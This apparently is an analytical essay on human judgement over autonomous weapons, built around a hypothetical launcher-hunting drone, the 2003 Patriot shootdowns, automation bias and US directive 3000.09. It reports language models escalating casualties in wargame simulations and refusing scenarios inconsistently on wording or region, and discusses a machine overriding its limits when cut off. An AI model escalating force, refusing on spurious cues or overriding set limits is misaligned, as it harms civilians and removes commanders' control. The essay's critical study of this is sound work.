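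Freedom from fear and anger doesn't guarantee steady behaviour either. In Drinkall's simulations, the expected casualties per civilian or dual-use strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, averaged over the three models. This may be because models trained on human writing about war also learn how people escalate. Soldiers also sometimes refuse criminal orders, whereas a drone does whatever its owners program it to do. Arkin's claim could still be right for some missions, but testing it requires comparing people and machines on the same task.

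### A soldier's account

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a friendly-fire mistake that had little to do with anger. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khost, eastern Afghanistan, and they were 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight. Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one with a gunshot and the other with a ricochet that nearly blinded him. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

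He concludes that a person should keep the decision to kill, at least in close combat on the ground. A figure at a window might be hanging out washing or preparing to shoot, and soldiers tell the difference by inferring intent from context. "AI computes; it does not judge," he writes. He would welcome software that combines sensor feeds and points out contradictions, and thinks it might have changed the outcome that day. He also accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them.

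The story supports his advice about software better than his conclusion about judgement. An experienced officer who knew his men made the wrong decision because every report supported it. An autonomous weapon given those reports would probably have fired too. A reliable map of friendly positions might have stopped either of them, and checking a target against such a map only requires following a rule. The case for human judgement has to rest on situations in which the information is correct but the rules still give a bad answer.

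### Lawful strikes that a person would withhold

Paul Scharre, another former Ranger, describes such a situation in his 2018 book *Army of None*. In 2004 his sniper team was hiding near Afghanistan's border with Pakistan when a girl of five or six walked around them with some goats. Fighters soon arrived, and the soldiers later realised she had been reporting their position by radio. As Scharre understands the law, she was taking part in hostilities, so they could lawfully have shot her, but nobody on the team suggested it.

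Programmers who had heard this story could add a rule against attacking children. They could add a rule for each new case, but only once somebody had thought of it, which is the weakness that Purves and colleagues identify. A learned model might do better, since its training text contains many stories about sparing children, but it might also treat the next unusual case as an ordinary one.

Something similar could happen in the launcher mission if the crew are using the launcher's winch to lift a fallen wall off a farmer. The launcher is warm, it is far from the hospital, and the farmer alone adds less than one expected casualty, so the governor's rules allow the strike. An officer watching the video might find the harm excessive. An officer who thought the strike lawful might still wait ten minutes, because the crew can't fire rockets while they are working the winch. Waiting would give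 up almost no military advantage and would probably save the farmer.

### Breaking a rule to save lives

Judgement can also favour using force when a rule forbids it. Suppose a rocket launcher stops 280 m from the hospital and its crew raise the tubes towards a town. The drone's warhead is too small to hurt anyone at the hospital from that distance, but the drone's orders forbid any strike within 300 m of the building. If the drone obeys, the rockets may kill dozens of people.

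Software that could make exceptions to the rule would depend, like a consequence engine, on uncertain forecasts about the crew and the town. Justified exceptions are also rare, so, as with rare launchers, most of those the software identifies are likely to be false. Suppose a force's drones find 1,000 launchers inside no-strike zones, and breaking the rule would save lives in 10 of those cases. The software correctly identifies 9 of the 10, but it also wrongly makes an exception in 5 per cent of the other 990, or about 50 cases. Only about 15 per cent of its exceptions would then be justified.

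The people who drew the zone may also have had reasons they didn't give the drone, such as oxygen tanks in an outbuilding or a promise to the hospital's staff. A human commander can also misjudge an exception, but can ask why the zone exists and who else could stop the launcher. The commander may also have the authority to waive the 300 m limit, because it is an order rather than a law. A jammed drone can do none of this, which is a strong reason not to let it make exceptions, even though some people will die who could have been saved.

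### Discretion only to hold fire

One response to these cases is to let the software use judgement in one direction only. It may withhold a strike that the rules allow, as in the farmer's case, but it may never carry out one that they forbid. In logical form:

strike only if (the rules allow it) ∧ (the model does not object)

As long as the rules aren't loosened, the model can't add to the strikes the governor would approve, however poor its judgement. A force could therefore use a model that it wouldn't trust to make the whole decision. But if planners widen the target profile because they expect the model to catch mistakes, the number of wrongful strikes could rise.

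The model will also stop some justified strikes. Suppose 100 strikes satisfy the rules but 10 of them are wrongful, and the model stops 7 of those 10 and 18 of the 90 justified ones. If each wrongful strike would have killed two civilians, the model saves 14 lives. But each justified strike it stops leaves a launcher intact. If each of those 18 launchers goes on to kill 0.5 civilians on average, 9 people die, and the model still does more good than harm. Above about 0.78 deaths per launcher, more lives are lost than saved.

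Counting deaths this way leaves out a moral difference. Many people think that killing civilians is worse than failing to stop an enemy from killing them, and the enemy is to blame for its own rockets. A force could therefore reasonably accept a veto that leads to somewhat more deaths than it prevents. But the people in the town depend on that force to protect them, and if the expected number of deaths there is high enough, holding fire no longer seems cautious.

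The veto also needs to be triggered by the right things, and refusals by current models often aren't. In *WARBENCH*, GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as many scenarios as Claude Opus 4.6 but complied with the law less often when it did answer. All three leading commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any scenario set in the former Soviet region, although the violence was similar. Johns and colleagues found that terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent" seemed to trigger some refusals. A drone with such a veto might protect civilians in one country but not in another, or refuse to attack a launcher because of how its orders were worded.

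For defence against incoming rockets, a veto makes little sense, because there are usually few civilians in the air and holding fire lets the rockets land. A general rule is harder to set for attacks on launchers. The commander can accept a veto that often stops justified strikes if the town under fire has already evacuated, but the same veto may lead to far too many deaths if thousands of people are still at home. Once jamming begins, the drone cannot find out whether they have left.

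## How people keep control before launch and during flight

Before launch, a commander can limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of strikes. During flight, an operator may be able to approve each target, veto a strike that the drone proposes, or recall or disarm the drone. Jamming removes the in-flight controls and leaves only the limits set before launch, so an officer who then learns that a town has been evacuated can't change what the drone does.

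### Limits set before launch

Before launch, a commander may have hours to study maps and consult a lawyer, but nobody yet knows where the launchers will be or who will be standing next to them. The drone stores the limits set during planning, so they still apply when its communications link fails.

Tighter limits on a mission's area and duration leave the commander less to foresee. Multiplying the area by the time gives a rough measure of how much. The launcher mission covers 100 km² for two hours, or 200 square-kilometre hours. If scouts have seen launchers in one wood of 4 km², and the commander allows twenty minutes, the figure drops to about 1.3. The chance of a surprise may not fall by as much, since a wood beside a main road can have more traffic than the rest of the mission area.

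A cap on strikes limits how many times a drone can repeat a mistake. A larger drone with four munitions and a faulty target profile could mistake four timber lorries for targets and destroy them all. With a cap of one strike, it would have to stop after the first lorry, and somebody could review the recording before sending the drone out again.

### Approval, veto and recall

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two firing modes for Patriot, an American air-defence missile system that entered service in the 1980s. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, and in automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can abort the missile in flight in either mode. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with the system for more than 35 years.

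The two modes differ most when the operator does nothing, whether because of distraction, doubt or a lost connection. The strike then goes ahead if the operator only has a veto, but not if the drone needs approval.

An approval can also go out of date. Suppose the operator approves a strike when the drone is 600 m from the launcher, or 30 seconds away at 20 m/s. The drone needs 60 m to react to an abort order and stop. It flies another 60 m if sending the picture, deciding and sending the order back take three seconds. An abort therefore works only if the danger comes into the camera's view while the drone is at least 120 m, or six seconds, from impact.

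Recalling a drone takes less information than approving a strike, because the operator only has to know that something has changed, such as the start of a ceasefire. However, the drone still has to receive the order. A force could program it to turn back after five minutes without a signal, but the enemy could then end any attack by jamming the signal. A timer that disarms the warhead after two hours avoids this problem, but if a ceasefire began in the first hour, a drone that missed the recall order could still strike until the timer ran out.

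### The bus under three settings

When the launcher parks beside the bus, fifty minutes after take-off, what happens next depends on the kind of control the force has chosen.

If every strike needs approval and the link works, the drone sends the operator a picture and waits. The operator can study it for a minute, ask for a view from another side, and refuse the strike. If the link is jammed, no approval arrives and the drone never attacks. This spares the people on the bus, but it also leaves the launcher intact, and the launcher may later fire at the town.

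Now suppose the drone attacks ten seconds after sending the picture unless the operator objects. If transmission takes two seconds, the operator has eight to notice the bus, consider who might be in it and press a key. If the link is jammed, no veto can reach the drone, and the outcome depends on when a programmer set the countdown to start. If it starts whether or not the picture got through, the drone attacks just as a fully autonomous weapon would. If it starts only when the operator's console acknowledges the picture, the drone holds fire. But an acknowledgement shows only that the console received the picture, not that the operator saw it.

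When people control the drone only through limits set at launch, nobody looks at the picture. If the commander has ordered the drone to hold fire when another vehicle is within 100 m, the order protects the bus as long as the software detects it. If the orders mention only the hospital, the drone may attack even though the bus is there.

| Setting | Bus with a working link | Bus under jamming |
|---|---|---|
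| Approval of each strike | Safe if the operator sees it and refuses | Safe, because the drone never attacks |
| Veto within ten seconds | Safe if the operator notices it in about eight seconds | Depends on how the software treats a missing reply |
| Limits set at launch | Safe if the orders cover it and the software detects it | The same |

A force can combine these settings. For example, an operator may approve each strike while the communications link works. If the link fails, the drone may attack only a launcher, and only if it detects no vehicle or person within 100 m of it. Some launchers will escape, but the commander will have decided in advance what the drone may do without contact with an operator.

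### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented failures of supervision come from the invasion of Iraq, when Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. The two incidents differed enough to test both approval and veto by human operators.

In March 2003 a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to base. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes how Patriot's computer classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's identification transponder didn't reply because of a fault its crew didn't know about. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the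 United States, which left the battery's crew with a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.

The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. They had been trained to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The inquiries emphasized different causes. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command blamed the transponder for the misidentification and found no negligence by the crew. The British board listed eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria, the rules of engagement and the crew's training. The British account is more useful to drone designers, because a faulty transponder explains the computer's error but not why the crew did not correct it in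 the minute they had.

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look before each shot. According to Hawley, batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. In April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries told them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. He had forgotten, or didn't know, that they were still in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. With no missile to hit, the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor destroyed it.

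According to a 2004 *Washington Post* report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, Central Command concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile. On either account, the extra people added little protection. If they were all relying on similar radar tracks, they weren't independent checks.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks but were a poor match for this war. Patriot engaged nine Iraqi missiles and, by mistake, two coalition aircraft, while the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties. That is roughly one mistake per 20,000 sorties, which would look very good in a test. The rate is only approximate because some aircraft never flew near a battery and others passed many. But because real missiles were so rare, the two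 mistakes made up 18 per cent of Patriot's eleven engagements. This is the same problem as in the example of ten launchers among a thousand vehicles, on a larger scale.

The board recommended more operator involvement and control. The Air Force had already gone further after the second shootdown by allowing Patriot units to fire only with its specific permission. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives before a unit can get permission, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war, though there were no more missiles to stop.

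As recently as December 2024, a US Navy ship shot down an American Super Hornet over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. Both people on board ejected safely.

### Why operators go along with the machine

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, attributes much of the crews' behaviour to automation bias, which he defines as unwarranted over-reliance on automation. It leads people to stop checking and do what the machine recommends.

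He doesn't mostly blame the crews. Engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are many more objects it can misidentify. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode, but came to rely on it after the 1991 Gulf War. It also cut their training. Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but the operators' training never covered those results. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Patriot cases to argue similarly that flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software contribute to military accidents.

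Long quiet periods make things worse. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's investigation, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Unlike these cases, an experiment can compare how people perform with and without automation. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task in which they had to watch a set of gauges. Some also had a computer that monitored the gauges and prompted them. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, while the gauges were always right. When the computer gave no prompt for an event, students who had it noticed the event 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. When it recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

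If the drone's software failed to mark the bus on 10 missions out of 100, an operator who performed like the students without a computer would miss the bus on an average of 0.3 of those 10 missions. An operator who had come to rely on the software's markings, like the other students, would miss it on 4.1. Trained crews watching video differ greatly from students reading gauges, so the size of the effect could be quite different. Still, a person checking a machine's work evidently isn't the same safeguard as a person doing the work alone.

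In a later experiment with a more military task, Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with advice from either a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI tended slightly to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew the most. If soldiers behave the same way, operators who take a short course on the software could trust it more than those who take none.

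That would fit Hawley's conclusion that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. He recommends training crews on hard cases so that they learn firsthand when the system fails. Instructors for the launcher drone could include unannounced recordings in which the software missed a bus. Operators could also mark what they see before the software's labels appear, though a ten-second veto window leaves almost no time for this.

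### Less time for more decisions

Kozlovski (2025) notes in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that people are now expected to supervise systems working "at a pace and scale far beyond human capabilities". Suppose, for illustration, that one operator can veto strikes by ten drones and has ten seconds to consider each proposed strike. If each drone proposes a strike every five minutes on average, at random times, the operator receives a proposal every 30 seconds on average. The chance that another arrives during the ten seconds allowed for the last one is 1 − e^(−10/30), or about 28 per cent. With thirty drones it is 63 per cent, so the operator usually has to neglect one proposal to consider another.

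Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that direct human control cancels the speed that makes military AI attractive. Their argument rests on military doctrine and offers no measurements of how long a person needs. It is convincing for incoming missiles, which leave no choice about how long to wait. It is less convincing for a parked launcher, because a multirotor can hover nearby and give the operator ten minutes to veto a strike instead of ten seconds. The launcher might fire in the meantime, so a commander still has to decide how long a wait is worth that risk, but the force shouldn't treat a short veto period as unavoidable.

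### Tracking and tracing

Diplomats and campaigners often call for "meaningful human control" over weapons without defining it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offers a definition based on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, a person controls an action if the mechanism that produces it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the mechanism through which people act, which leads them to two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

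The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it. They spell out this kind of response with conditional statements, which they borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For the bus, the statements would be:

- If a bus were beside the launcher, the drone would hold fire.
- If nothing beside the launcher gave a reason to hold fire, the drone would attack.

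A good record isn't enough to show either of them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Similarly, a drone might have spared every bus so far because it had learned to avoid roads. It might then attack a launcher next to a bus in a field. They accept that no system is perfect, so somebody has to decide how reliable the response must be.

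The reasons a drone responds to can come from designers, commanders or lawmakers as well as operators, so a drone can be under meaningful human control with nobody watching it. People can also make these reasons easier to track by keeping hard cases away from the machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that can't cope with cyclists. Similarly, people can restrict the drone to a small wood without civilians for twenty minutes.

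Jamming is still a problem when the reasons for a strike change during flight. The drone can respond to a bus because someone planned for that before launch, but if the commander learns that the targeted launchers have run out of rockets, a jammed drone can't receive that information.

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them to account. Suppose the engineers know that the software often misses buses from steep angles, but assume the commander will allow for it. The commander accepts responsibility for the mission but believes the software finds every bus. The condition isn't met, because no single person understands both the software's limits and their own responsibility. Something like this happened with Patriot, where testers knew about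 the misclassifications and crews didn't.

Meeting both conditions doesn't make an attack lawful. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that a weapon can't comply with the law of war and deliberately uses it for an illegal attack. The weapon does what the commander wants and the commander understands it perfectly, so the attack is under human control and the commander is to blame.

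They acknowledge that the definition also leaves much open. Two officers could accept it and still disagree about which reasons are relevant or how reliably the drone must respond to them. Somebody must settle those questions before an engineer can test the statements about the bus.

### Command instead of control

Hepworth and colleagues want to replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". They base this on mission command, a practice in many Western armies in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and why, set limits, and let them work out how. A machine would receive the commander's intent in a form it could process, then act on its own within that intent.

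They illustrate this with a fictional robot vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to report, with a recommendation, if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 per cent, and the vehicle's message doesn't get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, because the purpose is to save the soldier. The commander learns of this partway through and approves.

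This is sensible for an ambulance, because waiting by the tree for a signal could have killed the patient and the limit only concerned time. It would be a dangerous precedent for a weapon. A drone that couldn't reach anyone could use the same reasoning to strike a launcher inside the hospital zone, and approval afterwards wouldn't help anyone it had hurt. The link is also most likely to drop at a time that suits the enemy.

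Hepworth and colleagues insist on legal and ethical guardrails, so they might well treat the hospital zone as fixed and let the machine change only its route. Their story doesn't show how a machine would distinguish fixed limits from those it may change. The story is also weak evidence that a machine could interpret intent, because they made it up. They rely on it to rate "commander's intent" and "disciplined initiative" as applicable to machines, where an earlier assessment had answered "yes and no".

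An older version of the idea suits a jammed drone better. Kate Devitt proposed "advance control directives" in a 2023 paper, which Hepworth and colleagues credit for the term. She modelled them on the documents patients use to record decisions about their future medical care. The commander would state beforehand which well-defined actions the system may take in which situations, including any exceptions.

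Hepworth and colleagues disagree with Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven less than it appears. Hepworth and colleagues object that meaningful human control is impossible without a communications link, but they define such control as direct oversight with a chance to intervene, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven never required. The two groups do differ on how far a machine may depart from its instructions to serve the purpose behind them. For the use of force, the case for allowing such departures is weak.

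### The dispute over the "human in the loop"

Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, thinks it may be time to stop talking about humans "in the loop". He led work on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, so he is defending a policy he helped to write. He argues that the phrase suggests continuous oversight that even many ordinary weapons don't have. Warships have carried Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that shoots down incoming missiles, since 1980. When there are too many threats for a person to handle, an operator switches it to automatic. Horowitz also imagines an air-to-air missile that uses AI to find its target where communications don't work. Nobody could overrule it after launch, but a commander would have authorised the use of force and an operator would have fired it. He considers this human judgement and thinks it leaves a person accountable.

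Others think that authorising an attack in advance can't replace having a person involved at the moment of attack. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes preventing mistaken shootdowns as an essential role of human operators, though it concedes that the right balance between operator and machine is hard to achieve. Peter Asaro, whose argument about dignity also requires a human decision, holds that a person must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. On this view, a force that stops using the phrase may also remove the last check before an attack.

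Horowitz is right that the phrase is misleading. It makes guided missiles sound more closely supervised than they are, and it makes a bored operator with eight seconds to check a picture marked by software sound like a safeguard. Hawley reports that developers and users considered the Patriot requirement for "positive human control" satisfied by little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

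But Horowitz's missile is a poor comparison for the launcher drone, which flies for much longer. If the missile flies for one minute, a bus at 50 km/h covers about 800 m in that time, so what the operator knew at launch is probably still true. In two hours the same bus could cross the drone's whole search area ten times. Horowitz partly allows for this. He expects autonomous weapons to work best where the battlefield is "cleaner" and thinks an autonomous tank would need a large degree of human oversight. A drone searching countryside with roads and a hospital seems more like the tank.

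Requiring a person in the loop would protect the people on the bus only if the drone also held fire whenever it lost contact. In the launcher mission, the drone loses contact soon after take-off, so the requirement would in effect cancel the attack. Cancelling may be right if the town has already evacuated. If it hasn't, it may be better to send the drone with limits so narrow that it will probably return without firing.

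## What governments require of human judgement

An American commander couldn't send the launcher drone, even under very narrow limits, until the Pentagon had approved the weapon. The Department of Defense sets the conditions in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which it first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. The directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to have designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

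The directive doesn't define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls it "a flexible term", because the right level can differ between weapons, battlefields and functions of one weapon. The primer adds that human judgement means people decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and doesn't require manual control. On that reading, an officer who draws the search area, sets the two-hour limit and approves the target profile has already exercised judgement, and the drone may keep hunting for targets after jamming cuts its link.

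The directive doesn't forbid any particular weapon, though news reports have often described it as a ban on weapons that attack without a human decision. The Congressional Research Service says US policy prohibits neither developing nor using such weapons. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the directive's 2023 revision at the Pentagon, told reporters the same when it came out, according to Breaking Defense.

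### What the weapon must pass

Testers have to show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, and if it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator. If the launcher drone were jammed, it couldn't get that input, so it would have to break off at the edge of its box or at the end of its two hours.

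The directive defines failure broadly enough to include errors caused by decoys, jamming and false navigation signals, so a drone that dives at an inflatable launcher has failed even if its software ran exactly as written. But the duty to minimise failures means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and the directive gives no figure for "acceptable", so someone still has to choose one.

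Operators must be able to see which actions they perform and which the machine performs. The armed services must also certify that operators have learned the weapon's limits. Patriot crews in 2003 had not learned the limits of their system.

### Who needs senior approval

Most autonomous weapons need two further approvals. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve the weapon before formal development. The same officials must approve it again before it enters service, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. Among other things, they check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets. Several kinds of weapon are exempt, and the table shows how the exemptions apply to some examples.

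| Weapon and use | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that an operator locks on to one launcher | No | Semi-autonomous |
| Drone sent after two particular launchers that an operator selected | Probably not | The pair may count as a "specific target group" |
| Ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles under supervision | No | Supervised defence against objects |
| Drone that jams enemy radars by itself | No | Non-lethal, with no physical strike |
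| Drone that searches 100 km² for any launcher | Yes | Selects targets to attack |
| The same drone with an operator who can veto strikes | Yes | Supervision exempts only defensive uses |

A specific target group is a particular set of objects, such as one formation of tanks, not a model of tank. An operator who picks out the two launchers that have just fired from a certain wood may have selected a target, but one who orders an attack on any launcher of that model hasn't. Officials could avoid the senior review by limiting the weapon to such groups, which would usually also make missions safer. The limit works only if the drone attacks those two launchers and no others. For weapons that lock on after launch, the directive relies on tactics that make it likely that nothing else is in the sensor's view when it switches on, but no tactic could achieve that over 100 km² and two hours.

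The exemption for defence makes sense when missiles arrive faster than people can respond, but it appears to cover Patriot in automatic mode, the weapon with the best-documented record of mistaken engagements. An exempt weapon skips review by the three senior officials but must still meet the directive's requirements on design, testing and training.

The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver covers only that review, so the duties to design for human judgement and to carry out a legal review remain. A statute reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI laws, requires the secretary to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of any waiver, giving the reasons for it and its expected duration.

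### The revision and the Senate's clause

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that, according to CSIS. No revised version appears to be public, so the 2023 text is the latest that outsiders can read. Congress may learn of a change before the public does, because another statute requires the secretary to report any modification to the defence committees within 30 days.

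It isn't clear what a revision would change. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating the definitions without replacing them, while CSIS wants them to cover software that selects targets for other weapons. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine has already moved towards more autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an April 2026 revision in which the Pentagon foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of war may require completely autonomous ones. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. These accounts can both be true, since the revision's passage is about the future and the official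 was describing the present. But a policy of keeping a person in the loop would be stricter than the directive, which doesn't require one.

Congress may write some of the requirements into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June for the 2027 defence bill. The draft repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control. The weapon would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The draft would also put the Pentagon's review process into statute and create a database of failures and near misses.

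Whether the launcher drone can fly on once jamming starts depends on how the requirement is worded. It can't if operators must be able to intervene throughout a mission, but if the weapon only has to carry the equipment for intervention, a radio that works until the enemy jams it may be enough. Record-keeping is also difficult, because a drone that destroys itself on impact destroys its records too unless it transmits them first or drops a recorder.

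The version that the House Armed Services Committee approved on 5 June is shorter. It would require the Pentagon to update the directive, considering many of the same issues, but leaves more of the content to the department. The final bill had still not been settled in October 2026. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* noted this when discussing another Senate proposal, for a command responsible for robotic weapons.

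### What the auditors found

A written requirement has little effect without staff to apply it. The directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the Pentagon's strategy for "responsible AI". On 14 October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review of the strategy's progress. As of April, 29 of the strategy's 64 planned efforts were incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The division in charge had filled three of its ten posts. A council meant to share lessons between parts of the department had not met from late 2024 until August 2025.

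The GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects, including some that identify targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in the field. But four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment.

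The GAO surveyed only ten of the more than 300 projects that the Pentagon is building. Even if it had chosen them at random, a result of four in ten would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and most had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles. The principles come from a memo rather than a binding instruction, and the survey didn't test whether any weapon complied with Directive 3000.09. The staffing figures are stronger evidence of a problem because they don't depend on a sample.

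The Pentagon accepted the GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the division's staffing, but it had done neither by 22 October. Its officials had told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. The Senate draft relies on the Pentagon's operational test office to confirm that autonomous weapons work as expected, but Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

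Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said in January that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". When an enemy's launchers are firing on a town, a late weapon does mean more deaths. But an officer can't judge where to send a drone without knowing where its software fails, so cutting the people who find those failures also weakens the human judgement that the directive requires.

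### Legal review of software that changes

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each state that is studying, developing, acquiring or adopting a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. No international body checks the state's answer, and the article doesn't require the state to publish it. The United States hasn't ratified the Protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires a preliminary legal review before formal development and a full one before the weapon enters service.

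A single legal review works reasonably well for an artillery shell, because shells made ten years from now will have much the same blast and accuracy as the one that lawyers approved. But a drone's legality depends partly on its classifier, and one update can change the classifier in every drone in the force overnight.

Suppose the lawyers approve the launcher drone when its classifier raises a false alarm for 0.1 per cent of ordinary vehicles, or about one of the 990 in the search area. The enemy then starts hiding launchers under canvas, so engineers retrain the software to recognise them. The new version finds more launchers but raises false alarms for 0.5 per cent of ordinary vehicles, or about five in the same area. The conclusion that the drone can distinguish launchers from ordinary vehicles may no longer hold, even though its airframe, warhead and orders are the same.

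Repeating every test after every update may be impractical. If 100 drones need 25 days to fly enough test missions to show that errors are rare, a force that updates its software monthly would finish testing each version just before replacing it.

Going without updates would also be dangerous, because a force has to correct faults in its classifier quickly. Before a weapon enters service, the directive requires tests showing that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. It also requires further tests after later changes to confirm that they haven't weakened critical safety features.

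Under the directive, a changed weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. Small changes that add up to a substantial difference should therefore trigger a review, provided that somebody keeps measuring each version against the approved one. If each monthly update added 0.05 percentage points to the false-alarm rate, the rate would rise from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent in eight months without any single update looking substantial. Regular measurement is hard to count on when three officials out of ten don't know whether anyone will monitor their system.

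Lawyers could instead approve a weapon with measurable limits, such as no more than one false alarm per 1,000 vehicles on images that the developers have never seen. An update that stayed within the limits could go out after a short check, while one that exceeded them would return for review. The images would need regular replacement as conditions change. Even without an update, moving the drone from open desert to farmland could change the result of the legal review. The American directive covers a change of surroundings, but Article 36 refers only to a "new" weapon, which leaves states to decide when an altered or relocated weapon counts as new.

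Legal reviews are under pressure to move faster. In September 2026 Hegseth ordered lawyers to finish reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Ten days may be plenty for reviewing a jammer or a net, but it would be very little for a weapon that uses a learned classifier to fire by itself, unless the tests were already complete and the lawyers knew how to interpret them.

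### What the Geneva experts agreed

The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. A group of governmental experts spent three years on a "set of elements" for a possible instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. The group's chair later told a UN preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Some accounts give the date as 5 September because the talks ran past midnight.

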